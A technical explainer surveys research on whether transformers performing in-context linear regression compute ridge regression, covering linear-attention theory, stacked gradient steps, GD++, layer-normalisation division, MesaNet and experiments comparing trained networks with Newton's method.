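The lemma is roughly right when there are many more examples than dimensions. However, the synthetic experiments in *Bigger Is Safer* use 20 dimensions and 5 to 25 examples, with noise variance 0.1 and prior variance 1. At 25 examples, the optimal layer misses 46% of the signal and ridge regression misses about 2%, according to Chlon and Huang's formulas.

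*Bigger Is Safer* also reports checking its theory in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. Appendix C lists Lemma 3.1 among the verified results. The axioms it names are a duality theorem for worst-case distributions, Gaussian concentration and Fano's inequality, so the ridge equivalence is not a declared assumption. But the appendix doesn't print the formal version of the lemma, and a Lean proof establishes only that version, given its axioms and definitions. Since the lemma is false as written in English, the formal version must either be narrower, perhaps covering only the algebra of the ridge formula, or rest on a definition or axiom that already replaces the attention layer with ridge regression.

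The main theoretical results all depend on the lemma. Theorem 3.4 bounds the layer's loss when an adversary shifts the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ. Two scaling laws follow from this bound. The tolerable shift grows with the square root of the attention head's dimension m, and the number of extra examples needed grows with ρ². The proof starts by calculating how strongly ridge regression's prediction responds to a change in the task weights. Apart from noise, ridge regression never overestimates the size of these weights, because along an eigenvector of the Gram matrix with eigenvalue s, it returns a fraction s/(s + λ) of them. The layer can overestimate them, as it did when it returned a slope of 4 for a true slope of 2, so the bound would need a new proof for the actual layer.

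Even if one accepts the lemma, it doesn't explain why the head dimension m would affect robustness, because the ridge formula doesn't contain m. If optimal layers of every head size computed exactly ridge regression, they would make identical predictions and be equally robust. The claim that larger heads are safer comes from a separate assumption about how multi-head layers scale, which the proof uses to introduce the factor √(d/m).

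Some of the experiments can't test the lemma because they assume it. The direct check of Theorem 3.4, for example, simulates ridge regression itself. The bound holds in all 189 settings tried, which is evidence about ridge regression but not about whether attention implements it.

The experiment on 21 pretrained language models, by contrast, doesn't depend on the lemma or on what a linear layer computes. It flipped a growing share of the labels in the prompt and recorded the largest share at which accuracy stayed above 70%. In the Qwen2.5-Instruct family with four examples, this share rose from 0.37 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.60 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.57 at 7 billion. With eight examples, the 7-billion model (0.47) tolerated fewer flipped labels than the 1.5-billion model (0.51). The results only weakly support a square-root law in m, since the heads in that family come in only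 two sizes, 64 and 128.

### Task weights with a nonzero mean

So far, the task weights have had mean zero. If tasks have something in common, their weights instead scatter around a nonzero mean β, and a single attention layer has a second limitation.

Suppose w* is Gaussian with mean β and covariance I, and the labels have noise of variance σ². The Bayes-optimal predictor is then ridge regression centred on β:

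ŵ = β + (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀ(y − Xβ)

It starts from the typical task and uses the context only to estimate how the current task differs from it. With no context, it predicts β · xₙ₊₁.

Linear attention can't produce that starting prediction, because every term it adds to the query's label slot contains a factor from the context. If the context tokens are all zeros, the output is zero too. The layer can at best approximate a constant with a quantity that varies little between prompts, such as the average squared label, and the sampling error in that quantity is multiplied by the size of β.

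Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, prove a lower bound on the resulting loss. They compare linear attention alone with a block that adds a linear MLP, meaning two weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. For standard Gaussian inputs, the attention layer's best loss exceeds the block's best loss by at least

2‖β‖² / 3(n + 1)

With 20 dimensions, 40 noiseless examples and a β whose entries are all 10, the bound is 32.5. Ignoring the examples and always predicting β · xₙ₊₁ would give an error of only 20, so the best attention layer does worse than that.

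The MLP repairs this with one row of weights, (β, 1), which it applies to the query token after attention. To see how, follow the token through the block. It begins as (xₙ₊₁, 0). Attention adds the usual gradient-step prediction to the label slot, and it also subtracts (1/n)XᵀXΓxₙ₊₁ from the input slot, where Γ is a fixed matrix that acts as the preconditioner. The MLP then takes the dot product of the input slot with β and adds the label slot. When Γ is symmetric, the result is

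(β + (1/n)ΓXᵀ(y − Xβ)) · xₙ₊₁

which is the prediction after one preconditioned gradient step that starts from β instead of zero. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that every optimal block computes this kind of step, and that its loss doesn't depend on β. They also show that gradient flow finds the best β and Γ when it trains those two quantities directly, though they leave open whether training the block's own weight matrices does the same.

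They also tested the role of the MLP in a larger network, a 6-layer GPT-2 with softmax attention, on noiseless problems with 20 dimensions and 40 examples. With zero-mean tasks, the loss was 0.003 with MLPs and 0.024 without. When every entry of the task mean was 10, the loss was 0.013 with MLPs and 8.871 without. The theorem doesn't cover this network, but the MLPs evidently matter there too.

The block still isn't doing ridge regression. Its output is still a cubic polynomial after adding a linear MLP, and Γ is fixed, as the preconditioner A was. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett show that the block comes within a constant factor of the Bayes-optimal predictor when the signal variance is at most a constant multiple of the noise variance. Without noise, there is no such guarantee. In the example with 20 dimensions and 40 examples, the optimal block misses 34% of the variation between tasks, the same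 34% that the attention layer missed when β was zero, while ridge regression centred on β recovers all the variation.

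## What does it take to get from one gradient step to ridge regression?

Extra layers can close most of the gap between a single linear layer and ridge regression, because they let the network approximate ridge regression's matrix inverse with a polynomial in the prompt's own Gram matrix. To compute the inverse exactly, the network also needs a division operation.

### Stacking gradient steps

The first hand-built layer replaces the context labels with residuals, and a second layer takes another gradient step on those residuals. In the example with w* = (3, −1), the first layer predicted 6 instead of 5 and left residuals of 0.5 and −1.5. The second layer adds (0.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 3)/2 = −1.75, which brings the prediction to 4.25. A third layer brings it to 4.875.

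Ahn and colleagues state the general version as their Lemma 1. Suppose each layer changes only the labels and leaves the inputs alone, and let Aₗ be the input part of layer l's key–query matrix. Then L layers compute exactly L steps of

wₗ₊₁ = wₗ + (1/n) Aₗ Xᵀ(y − Xwₗ)

starting from zero. This is preconditioned gradient descent, with a separate preconditioner for each layer. Each Aₗ is still fixed after pretraining, but from the second step onwards the update contains XᵀXwₗ, so the result depends on the inputs in this particular prompt.

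### Why stopping early resembles a ridge penalty

To compare L plain steps with ridge regression, split the problem along the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix. Consider a direction with eigenvalue s, and take steps of size η on the summed loss. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the least-squares solution by 1 − ηs. After L steps from zero, gradient descent has therefore recovered the fraction

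1 − (1 − ηs)^L

of the least-squares weight in that direction. Ridge regression recovers s/(s + λ). Both fractions are small for directions in which the inputs barely vary, and those are the directions where label noise does the most damage.

For small s, the first fraction is about ηLs and the second about s/λ, so L steps act roughly like a penalty of λ = 1/(ηL). Four steps of size 0.5 correspond to λ = 0.5:

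| Eigenvalue s | Four gradient steps, η = 0.5 | Ridge, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 29% |
| 1 | 94% | 67% |
| 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | −406% | 91% |

Gradient descent matches ridge regression well at the top of the table and poorly further down. It shrinks the well-measured directions much less than ridge regression does and, unlike ridge regression, diverges once ηs exceeds 2. More steps of the same kind don't help with noisy labels, because the regularisation comes from the number and size of the steps, and taking more of them leads to the least-squares solution instead of the ridge solution.

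Handling badly conditioned inputs through depth also takes many layers. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 100 times the smallest, and the goal is to recover every direction to within 1%. Gradient descent needs 231 steps with the best single step size, or 27 with the best schedule of different step sizes, which comes from Chebyshev polynomials.

### What the theorems prove about deeper networks

Lemma 1 shows only that a deep linear transformer can run gradient descent. It is harder to determine whether the best weights do so, and Ahn and colleagues' results on this get weaker as the network gets deeper.

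Their Theorem 2 covers two-layer networks with noiseless labels and standard Gaussian inputs and task weights. It considers only networks of the form in Lemma 1 with symmetric preconditioners, a restriction that already forces them to take gradient steps. Among these networks, some pair of diagonal preconditioners attains the global minimum of the loss, which corresponds to two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. The theorem doesn't specify the step sizes.

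Theorem 3 applies to networks with any number of layers, when the inputs have covariance C and the task weights have covariance C⁻¹. It shows that the gradient of the loss comes arbitrarily close to zero within the set of networks whose preconditioners are all multiples of C⁻¹. The proof constructs a path that stays inside this set while the loss falls as fast as it would under gradient flow. Since the loss can't drop below zero, the gradient must become arbitrarily small along the path. According to a footnote, the set may contain no point where the gradient is exactly zero. The theorem is therefore slightly weaker than the usual summary, that preconditioned gradient descent is a critical point for deep networks, and much weaker than the claim that "deep linear transformers optimally implement gradient descent."

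Experiments by Ahn and colleagues suggest a stronger result than their theorem proves. They trained three layers of the restricted form on 5-dimensional problems with 20 examples, where the input variances ranged from 0.0625 to 1 along randomly rotated axes. Over five runs, the loss fell almost to zero and all three preconditioners converged to multiples of C⁻¹. The preconditioners stayed as far from multiples of the identity as they had been at the start, which rules out plain gradient descent. Because the restriction applied throughout, the experiment shows which preconditioners training produces, but not whether an unrestricted network would leave its inputs unchanged.

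Free networks do not, as it turns out.

### GD++: changing the inputs as well as the labels

When von Oswald and colleagues trained deeper linear transformers without this restriction, the networks generally beat the same number of gradient steps. The extra accuracy came from a second use of the attention scores. A layer already computes xⱼ · xᵢ for every context token j and every token i. If the value matrix keeps the input part of each token, multiplied by −γ, as well as the label, then the layer also updates the inputs:

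xᵢ ← xᵢ − γ Σⱼ xⱼ(xⱼ · xᵢ) = (I − γXᵀX)xᵢ

The query goes through the same transformation. If the transformation doesn't map any direction to zero, the noiseless labels are still a linear function of the new inputs, so the regression problem is the same in different coordinates. Von Oswald and colleagues named the combination of this update with a gradient step GD++.

The new coordinates are better conditioned. Write G for the Gram matrix. The transformation replaces it with (I − γG)G(I − γG), so an eigenvalue s becomes

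s(1 − γs)²

Larger eigenvalues shrink more, and small ones barely change. The best-behaved choice is γ = 1/(3s_max), where s_max is the largest eigenvalue. The expression s(1 − γs)² then rises until s = 1/(3γ) = s_max and is flat there, so the eigenvalues keep their order and the largest ones bunch together.

Eigenvalues of 1 and 0.2 have a ratio of 5. One step with γ = 1/3 changes them to 0.444 and 0.174, a ratio of 2.55. Repeating the step, with γ reset each time, reduces the ratio to 1.50, then 1.10, then 1.007. Once all the eigenvalues are nearly equal, a single gradient step of the right size recovers every direction almost completely.

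Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues turned this into a convergence theorem in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024). While the ratio κ of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue is large, each transformation reduces it by a constant factor. Once κ is 1 + δ for a small δ, the next transformation reduces it to about 1 + ¾δ². The number of layers needed for accuracy ε is therefore of order log κ + log log(1/ε), a rate typical of second-order methods such as Newton's. For the problem with κ = 100, eight transformations and one gradient step are enough, whereas ordinary gradient descent needs 231 steps. Nine layers arranged this way reach the 6,560th power of the Gram matrix, compared with the eighth power for nine plain gradient steps.

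This is again a claim about what the architecture can do, and in it γ can depend on the range of the eigenvalues. A trained network has to use the same γ for every prompt, so if the inputs are much larger than in pretraining, the transformation can magnify the biggest eigenvalue instead of shrinking it.

Theorem 4 of Ahn and colleagues extends Theorem 3 to layers that may transform their inputs. The set now contains networks with preconditioners proportional to C⁻¹ and input transformations proportional to the identity, which is GD++ when C is the identity. As before, the theorem guarantees that the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero within this set, but not that the loss is minimal. Ahn and colleagues also prove that the loss can have several critical points. In their experiment for this case, with three layers and 10 examples in 5 dimensions, training converged to the predicted form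 and the loss again approached zero. The learned step sizes grew from layer to layer, which makes sense if later layers receive better-conditioned inputs.

The evidence that freely trained networks use GD++ is strongest for small networks that reuse the same layer. Von Oswald and colleagues applied one layer twice and found that GD++ with a tuned γ matched the trained model's loss and predictions, including on inputs larger than those in training. Averaging the trained weights with hand-built GD++ weights also left the loss unchanged. For five layers with separate weights, they had to tune ten numbers, a step size and a γ for each layer. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the loss. They attribute this to rescalings between layers that their correction doesn't undo. That explanation is plausible, but the five-layer result still shows a match only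 in behaviour, not in weights.

### Prompts with unknown noise

So far the number of layers and the step sizes have set the amount of shrinkage, and both are the same for every prompt. If the noise level varies between prompts, a good predictor has to estimate it from the context and shrink more when it is higher.

Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on this problem, with 20 examples in 10 dimensions. The noise in each prompt had its own standard deviation σ, drawn either uniformly from a range or from a short list. They compared unrestricted single-head networks with networks restricted to GD++ and with two kinds of ridge regression. One kind uses the same penalty for every prompt, and the other estimates the noise from the least-squares residuals, with two constants tuned for each noise distribution. The table shows how much the loss of seven-layer networks exceeds that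 of ridge regression given the true σ.

| Noise level σ | GD++ | Unrestricted linear transformer | Ridge, one penalty | Ridge, estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 3 | 0.161 | 0.025 | 0.161 | 0.023 |
| Uniform, 0 to 5 | 0.344 | 0.047 | 0.365 | 0.049 |
| Uniform, 0 to 7 | 0.530 | 0.057 | 0.530 | 0.068 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.222 | 0.010 | 0.222 | 0.021 |

GD++ does about as well as ridge regression with a single compromise penalty, and extra layers don't improve it. The unrestricted networks match or beat ridge regression with estimated noise in most cases, though they have no way to invert a matrix. They can beat this baseline without beating the Bayes-optimal predictor, because ridge regression with one estimate of σ is not optimal when σ is unknown. The optimal predictor is then an average of ridge solutions for different noise levels, weighted by how probable each level is given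 the context.

Vladymyrov and colleagues found that restricting the weight matrices to diagonal ones lost little accuracy in most settings and left only four numbers per layer. Two of them produce GD++, one by controlling the gradient step and the other by controlling the transformation of the inputs. The other two let a network with fixed weights adapt its shrinkage to each prompt. The third multiplies every label by one plus a constant times Σyᵢ², the sum of the squared labels at that layer. When the constant is negative, noisier prompts get more shrinkage. The fourth mixes labels into the inputs, which roughly amounts to making the next gradient step smaller when the residuals are large.

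A limiting case shows how the label rescaling works. If the inputs have variance 1/n, then as n grows, XᵀX approaches the identity and each label becomes almost entirely noise. In this limit, ridge regression multiplies Xᵀy by 1/(1 + σ²), and the average squared label is σ². One layer takes a gradient step and the next rescales, so together they multiply Xᵀy by c + bσ², where training can choose the constants c and b. This multiplier is linear in σ² and ridge regression's is not, so the layers can match ridge regression exactly at two noise levels but not at all of them. For σ = 1 and σ = 3, ridge regression's multipliers are 0.5 and 0.1, which gives c = 0.55 and b = −0.05. With these constants, the network would multiply by 0.35 at σ = 2, where ridge regression multiplies by 0.2, and its multiplier would be negative at σ = 5.

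More layers can fit more of the curve, but only where there is training data. When trained with σ equal to 1 or 3, the unrestricted networks had lower loss than the diagonal ones at those two noise levels but higher loss at levels absent from training.

Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that the prediction at every layer of a linear transformer is the dot product of the original query and some weight vector. This vector can depend on the context in complicated ways, but the prediction is always linear in the query, whatever the transformer's weights.

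### When is the extra depth worth having?

The best use of depth depends on what changes between prompts. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) derived this in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* for networks whose layers all share one preconditioner and, unlike GD++, leave the inputs unchanged. Such a network with L layers therefore takes L identical steps of preconditioned gradient descent.

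First, suppose the inputs have the same variance in every direction. The error then depends on α = n/d, the number of examples per dimension. In the limit of high dimensions, one layer misses a share 1/(1 + α) of the signal. The paper prints the square of this, but its own loss formula gives the unsquared value, which also agrees with the exact single-layer result. With unlimited depth, the missed share is 1 − α if there are fewer examples than dimensions, and zero otherwise. At two examples per dimension, the paper's formula gives a missed share of 33% for one layer, 19% for two and 8% for four. As α grows, the missed share goes to zero at every depth, so adding layers stops making a difference.

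The input transformation makes a large difference here. Four identical steps cut the single-layer error by a factor of 4 in this calculation. The four-layer GD++ networks of Vladymyrov and colleagues, also trained with two noiseless examples per dimension, cut it by a factor of about 18,000.

When input variances differ between directions but stay the same in every prompt, one layer is again enough with long contexts, because pretraining can store C⁻¹ in the preconditioner. If the covariance then changes, extra layers help correct for smaller inputs but can amplify the error from larger ones. If every input variance becomes r times what it was in pretraining, L layers leave an error of (1 − r)^L times the task weights. Halving the inputs makes r = 0.25, so the error is 75% of the task weights with one layer and 32% with four. Doubling them makes r = 4, and the error grows from 3 times the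 weights with one layer to 81 times with four.

In the third setting, Bordelon and colleagues keep the variances fixed but randomly rotate their directions for each prompt, so no stored preconditioner can fit every prompt. Training by gradient flow from zero initialization keeps the shared matrix a multiple of the identity, so the model performs plain gradient descent. Depth then helps even when the context is unlimited.

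They derive a power law for how much it helps. Suppose the k-th largest variance falls like k^(−ν), and the share of the signal beyond the first k directions falls like k^(−νβ). Here ν measures how quickly the input variances decay, and β how much of the signal lies in the large-variance directions. L gradient steps recover the directions whose variance is above roughly 1/L, which are the first L^(1/ν). The signal beyond them is

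(L^(1/ν))^(−νβ) = L^(−β)

so the loss falls as L^(−β). Limiting the network to N features per input adds an error of order N^(−νβ). Balancing the two errors gives L proportional to N^ν, so the best ratio of depth to width depends on the data.

This law describes the solution their training process finds, which may not be the best one. When the inputs have variances of 4 and 1 along two randomly rotated directions, and the context is unlimited and noiseless, the best single step leaves an error of 0.55 and the best two identical steps leave 0.24. Two different steps, of size 1/4 and 1, leave no error, because the first removes it in one direction and the second in the other. Bordelon and colleagues show that layers with separate weights keep equal step sizes if they start equal, so gradient flow from zero never reaches this solution. A random start breaks the symmetry. Allowing the layers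 to transform their inputs should also beat the power law, since GD++ reaches small-variance directions exponentially faster.

Bordelon and colleagues also trained softmax models with the Adam optimiser and found that depth still helped. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* proposes a different mechanism for nonlinear attention, in which the layers behave like an ensemble whose errors average out, so the loss falls in inverse proportion to depth.

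### Getting the division from layer normalisation

Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, can perform the missing division. It subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. Akyürek and colleagues used it for the division in their ridge construction.

Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, applied the idea to regression with one input variable and an intercept. The least-squares slope is C/V, where V is the variance of the context inputs and C is their covariance with the labels. The network has two layers, two attention heads and four entries per token. The first layer subtracts the means of x and y. In the second, attention computes V and C and fills the four slots of a token with

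V, δC(x − x̄), −δC(x − x̄), −V

where δ is a tiny constant. These numbers average to zero, and because the middle two are so small, their standard deviation is almost exactly V/√2. Normalising the token therefore divides the middle entries by V, up to a constant. The output weights scale them back up, which gives the least-squares prediction.

Hagiwara tested whether training finds this construction by training ten networks on contexts of 50 examples, using the least-squares predictions as targets and a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. If a network uses the construction, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second normalisation should track 1/V from prompt to prompt. The correlation was above 0.9 in only two of the ten runs, so most of these networks must be doing something else. The most accurate run had a correlation of 0.51, and another run with nearly the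 same error as the more accurate of the two high-correlation runs had a correlation of 0.10.

This first construction needs a long context because its averages include the query's token, which distorts them. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, removed the problem with a mask that excludes the query. The errors fell roughly tenfold in most runs. Two of the ten runs again had correlations above 0.9, and this time the most accurate run was one of them, with a correlation of 0.97.

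Hagiwara then examined that network by regressing its output on the terms of the least-squares formula and several irrelevant ones. The relevant terms had coefficients within 0.3% of their correct values, and the others were close to zero. The network's internals matched the construction less closely. The query's token carried the slope as expected, but much of the intercept came from the other 50 tokens, along with unrelated terms that cancelled in the sum. Hagiwara treats these differences as alternative ways of writing the same computation. That is reasonable for this run, but it is little evidence about the eight runs with weaker correlations.

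The task is also a weak test of division. With 50 standard Gaussian inputs, V is close to 1 in every prompt, so dividing by it changes little. Four steps of ordinary gradient descent with a well-chosen step size had an average error of 0.000061 on the same data, compared with 0.000058 for the best network. Prompts with widely varying V would separate the two methods much better.

### Building the ridge solution into the layer

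The other way to get the inverse is to design a layer that computes it. In their first paper on in-context gradient descent, von Oswald and colleagues suggested replacing the single gradient step in an attention layer with the optimal solution to a regression problem. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) did this in small language models.

Linear attention keeps a running sum of products of values and keys, G = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ, and returns Gq for a query vector q. (G here is the paper's symbol and not the Gram matrix.) The Mesa layer also keeps H = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ, and returns

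G(H + Λ)⁻¹q

where Λ is a learned diagonal matrix with positive entries. If the keys are the context inputs, the values are their labels and q is the query input, then H is the Gram matrix XᵀX and G is the transpose of Xᵀy. With Λ = λI, the output is exactly the ridge prediction. On the prompt with two copies of the pair (1, 2), for example, G is 4 and H is 2, so with Λ = 1 the layer returns a slope of 4/3, as ridge regression does. The full version also has learned gates that reduce the weight of older tokens, which makes it a ridge regression that gradually forgets.

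The layer solves (H + Λ)q* = q with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver that needs only products of H with a vector, so it never has to form the inverse. It then returns Gq*. Each of those products has the same form as linear attention, so existing fast code can compute them in parallel. The layer reduces to ordinary gated linear attention with no iterations, and needs roughly k times the arithmetic with k iterations. An earlier Mesa layer updated the inverse one token at a time, which was slow to train and numerically unstable once the layer could forget. The solver can also stop as soon as its error is small enough, so well-conditioned contexts take fewer iterations. A plain stack of layers can't do this because its depth is the same for every prompt.

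Von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNets with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters on SlimPajama, a large collection of text. At each size, the MesaNet had lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) than a transformer with the same overall design. It also had lower perplexity than Mamba2, xLSTM, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, which are recurrent models whose update rules need less computation. The recurrent models, including MesaNet, outperformed transformers mostly on tokens early in a sequence, while transformers were better on later ones. MesaNet also beat the other recurrent models on benchmarks of in-context learning and recall, but it was worse than transformers at recalling specific items from the context. A transformer keeps every earlier token available, whereas a Mesa layer compresses them all into two matrices of fixed size.

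## Do full transformers trained on regression use ridge regression?

On prompts like those in pretraining, a full transformer's predictions almost exactly match those of ridge regression with the correct penalty. The predictions differ when the labels are much larger than in pretraining, or when the inputs point in directions that pretraining left out. The trained network may therefore contain a procedure that works like ridge regression on familiar inputs, but it is not a general ridge solver.

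The regression experiments below draw new task weights for every prompt. (With a short fixed list of tasks, the network can learn something else.)

### Agreement with textbook algorithms

The case for ridge regression rests mainly on *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022). Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression in 8 dimensions and compared the best one, which had 16 layers, with textbook algorithms. They measured agreement by the average squared gap between two predictors' answers (the squared prediction difference) and by the distance between their weight vectors (the implicit linear weight difference). To find the transformer's implied weight vector, they gave it one context with many queries and fitted a vector to its answers.

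Contexts with fewer examples than dimensions are the most informative, because predictors that fit the noiseless examples perfectly can still differ on new inputs. The transformer's predictions were consistently close to those of least squares, which picks the shortest weight vector that fits the examples. They were much further from those of nearest-neighbour averaging, a single gradient step, and one pass of gradient descent through the examples.

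Akyürek and colleagues then added label noise, which makes the correct ridge penalty σ²/τ², the noise variance divided by the variance of the task weights. They varied this ratio in training and compared the transformer with ridge regression at five penalties. The table gives the squared prediction difference per dimension, in units of 0.00001, averaged over contexts with fewer than 8 examples.

| Compared with | σ²/τ² = 0 | 1/16 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
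|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | **1.3** | 13 | 40 | 151 | 413 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/16 | 11 | **3.3** | 11 | 82 | 292 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/9 | 35 | 9.7 | **3.9** | 45 | 215 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/4 | 169 | 86 | 44 | **3.3** | 68 |
| Ridge, λ = 4/9 | 483 | 309 | 221 | 75 | **6.1** |

In every column, the closest match is the penalty that Bayes' rule prescribes.

When the noise level is the same throughout pretraining, the network can store the penalty in its weights instead of estimating it from the prompt. *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) reports an experiment that suggests it does. They trained a transformer on noisy labels and tested it on noiseless ones. Its error was similar to ridge regression's, and worse than that of least squares or a transformer trained without noise. In other words, it kept shrinking its estimates even when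 the labels had no noise.

### Does the algorithm change with depth?

Akyürek and colleagues also varied the number of layers, this time without label noise, and compared each network with nine candidate predictors. One-layer transformers were closest to a single gradient step, networks with two to four layers to ridge regression, and networks with eight or more layers to least squares. Widening the network produced a similar progression on a 16-dimensional problem.

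The ridge stage is odd because the correct penalty without noise is zero, so ridge regression itself shouldn't improve a two-layer network's predictions. More likely, the small networks can't finish solving the problem. Stopping an iterative solver early can look much like adding a ridge penalty, as the earlier comparison with four gradient steps showed. None of the nine candidates takes two or more gradient steps on the whole context, so the experiment can't distinguish ridge regression from an unfinished solver.

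For one-layer transformers, even the closest candidate was a poor match. The step sizes may be part of the reason. As the paper writes the update, its two versions of the gradient step use η = 0.02 and η = 0.04 on the summed loss. Both are smaller than the best step size for noiseless data, 1/(n + d + 1), which is between 0.06 and 0.1 for one to seven examples in 8 dimensions. The networks also have softmax attention and MLPs, so the theorems about a single linear layer don't apply to them.

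### What probes find inside the network

A network could produce ridge predictions without computing the quantities in the ridge formula. To look for those quantities, Akyürek and colleagues used probes, small models trained to read a chosen quantity from a frozen network's hidden vectors. They probed for Xᵀy and the least-squares weight vector in a four-dimensional problem.

The probes recovered Xᵀy from about layer 7 of 16 and the weight vector from about layer 12. Two-layer MLP probes did better than linear ones, so the network stores both quantities in a nonlinear form, unlike the hand-built constructions.

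A nonlinear probe might compute its target itself instead of finding it in the network, but two checks make this less likely. Probes did badly on the input layer, so the network must do much of the computation. Akyürek and colleagues also trained a transformer on tasks that all had the same weight vector, so it had no need to learn from the context. Probes recovered the moments much less accurately from that network.

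The results show that the hidden vectors contain this information, but not that later layers use it. The probes would also succeed if the network reached its prediction by another route and the weight vector were a by-product. The order in which the quantities appear doesn't identify the algorithm either, because gradient descent, least squares and ridge regression all turn Xᵀy into a weight vector. They differ in how they use the Gram matrix XᵀX, which was not one of the two probe targets. Akyürek and colleagues call this part of their evidence preliminary.

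### Comparing layers with iterations

If a transformer runs an iterative algorithm, its predictions should improve from layer to layer at that algorithm's rate. Fu, Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing transformers with gradient descent and the iterative Newton method (*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, 2023).

Iterative Newton finds an inverse using only multiplication and subtraction. To compute 1/s, start from a guess m and replace it with 2m − sm². For s = 4 and a first guess of 0.2, the next guesses are 0.24 and 0.2496. The relative error falls from 0.2 to 0.04 to 0.0016, because each iteration squares it. For the Gram matrix G = XᵀX, the same update is

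M ← 2M − MGM

and MXᵀy approaches the least-squares weights.

In the earlier problem, where the largest eigenvalue is 100 times the smallest, gradient descent needs 231 steps. Newton's method needs 16 iterations if it starts from G divided by the square of G's largest eigenvalue, and two more iterations reduce the error to about 4 × 10⁻¹². In general, if κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest and ε is the target accuracy, gradient descent needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps. Newton's method converges much faster, at the same rate as GD++.

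Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-type network on the noiseless 20-dimensional problems of Garg and colleagues. To measure the errors at each layer, they froze the network and retrained only the final linear readout on that layer's output. They then looked for the number of Newton iterations, or gradient steps, that produced the most similar errors.

Between layers 3 and 9, each extra layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers changed the predictions little, since the predictions were already close to those of least squares.

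The transformer also handled badly conditioned inputs. Fu and colleagues set half the input variances to 100 and half to 1, then rotated the axes at random for each prompt so that no fixed preconditioner could correct for the unequal variances. The transformer still closely matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as with equal variances. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge.

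Fu and colleagues conclude from these results that the network uses a second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. They don't claim that it is Newton's method specifically, because layers also correspond to iterations of BFGS, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients. Two methods that use less curvature information, conjugate gradient and limited-memory BFGS, converged more slowly than the transformer.

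The overall similarity scores add little to this evidence. The cosine similarity between the transformer's errors and those of Newton's method was 0.991, compared with 0.957 for gradient descent. Each score covers a whole sequence of predictions, made with 1 to 40 examples in the context. Without noise, an accurate solver makes almost all of its errors in the first 20 predictions, when the context doesn't yet determine the weights. Any near-optimal predictor makes nearly the same errors there, so we should expect high scores.

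The layer-by-layer rates are better evidence. Pretraining penalises only the final output, so a network could reach the same loss with useless predictions until its last layer. The steady improvement therefore reflects how this network works. Fu and colleagues saw the same trend when they compared implied weight vectors, a measure that the early errors don't dominate. The method can also give a negative result, as it did for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads the prompt one token at a time. The LSTM's predictions did not improve across layers, and its errors were closest to those of gradient descent on one example at a time.

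The results rule out one ordinary gradient step per layer, but not every method derived from gradient descent. GD++ is one such method, and it converges at a second-order rate, which Fu and colleagues cite as support for their conclusion.

### Do the known constructions explain the trained networks?

Several papers prove that full transformers can compute ridge regression or least squares, but the constructions differ from what trained networks appear to do.

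The ridge construction of Akyürek and colleagues adds one example at a time, so the number of layers grows with the length of the context. Their trained networks handled contexts of up to 40 examples with 16 layers or fewer. The construction also requires a hidden vector whose size grows with the square of the input dimension. But trained networks gave predictions similar to those of ridge regression with hidden vectors of only 16 numbers for 8-dimensional inputs and 32 for 16-dimensional inputs.

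In *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), Bai, Chen and colleagues construct a transformer that approximates ridge regression to any desired accuracy by running gradient descent inside the network. For suitable data, the number of layers needs to grow only logarithmically to reach the best possible rate for linear regression, an excess error of about dσ²/n, up to logarithmic factors. A version of the ridge construction comes close to the Bayes-optimal predictor.

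They also construct transformers that choose between algorithms. One selects a ridge penalty by its validation error, the error on examples not used in the fit. Such a network could handle prompts with different noise levels, for which a single stored penalty is a compromise. The construction shows that the architecture can implement this selection, but not that pretraining leads to it.

Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run k iterations of Newton's method with k + 8 layers, using hidden vectors whose size grows in proportion to d. The proof replaces softmax with a ReLU and lets every token attend to every other. With 12 layers, this construction could run only four iterations, but the trained 12-layer network matched 21, so the trained network is not using this construction.

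### What happens when the labels are ten times larger?

Least squares, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, gradient descent from zero and Newton's method all multiply the labels by a matrix that depends only on the inputs, which makes them easy to test. If every label in a noiseless prompt becomes ten times larger, the prediction and its error do too, so the squared error becomes exactly 100 times larger.

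Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, ran this test on a 12-layer transformer trained on 5-dimensional problems with 20 examples. They scaled the hidden weight vector, and with it the labels, but did not change the distribution of the context inputs, although they describe the test as scaling the inputs. At ten times the original scale, the transformer's squared error was about 10⁸ times larger, a million times the increase for any of the four algorithms.

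This is strong evidence that the network as a whole does not carry out any of them. A single layer of linear attention does better on this test than a full transformer, although it is much less accurate on familiar prompts. It passes perfectly because its prediction is a fixed matrix times Xᵀy.

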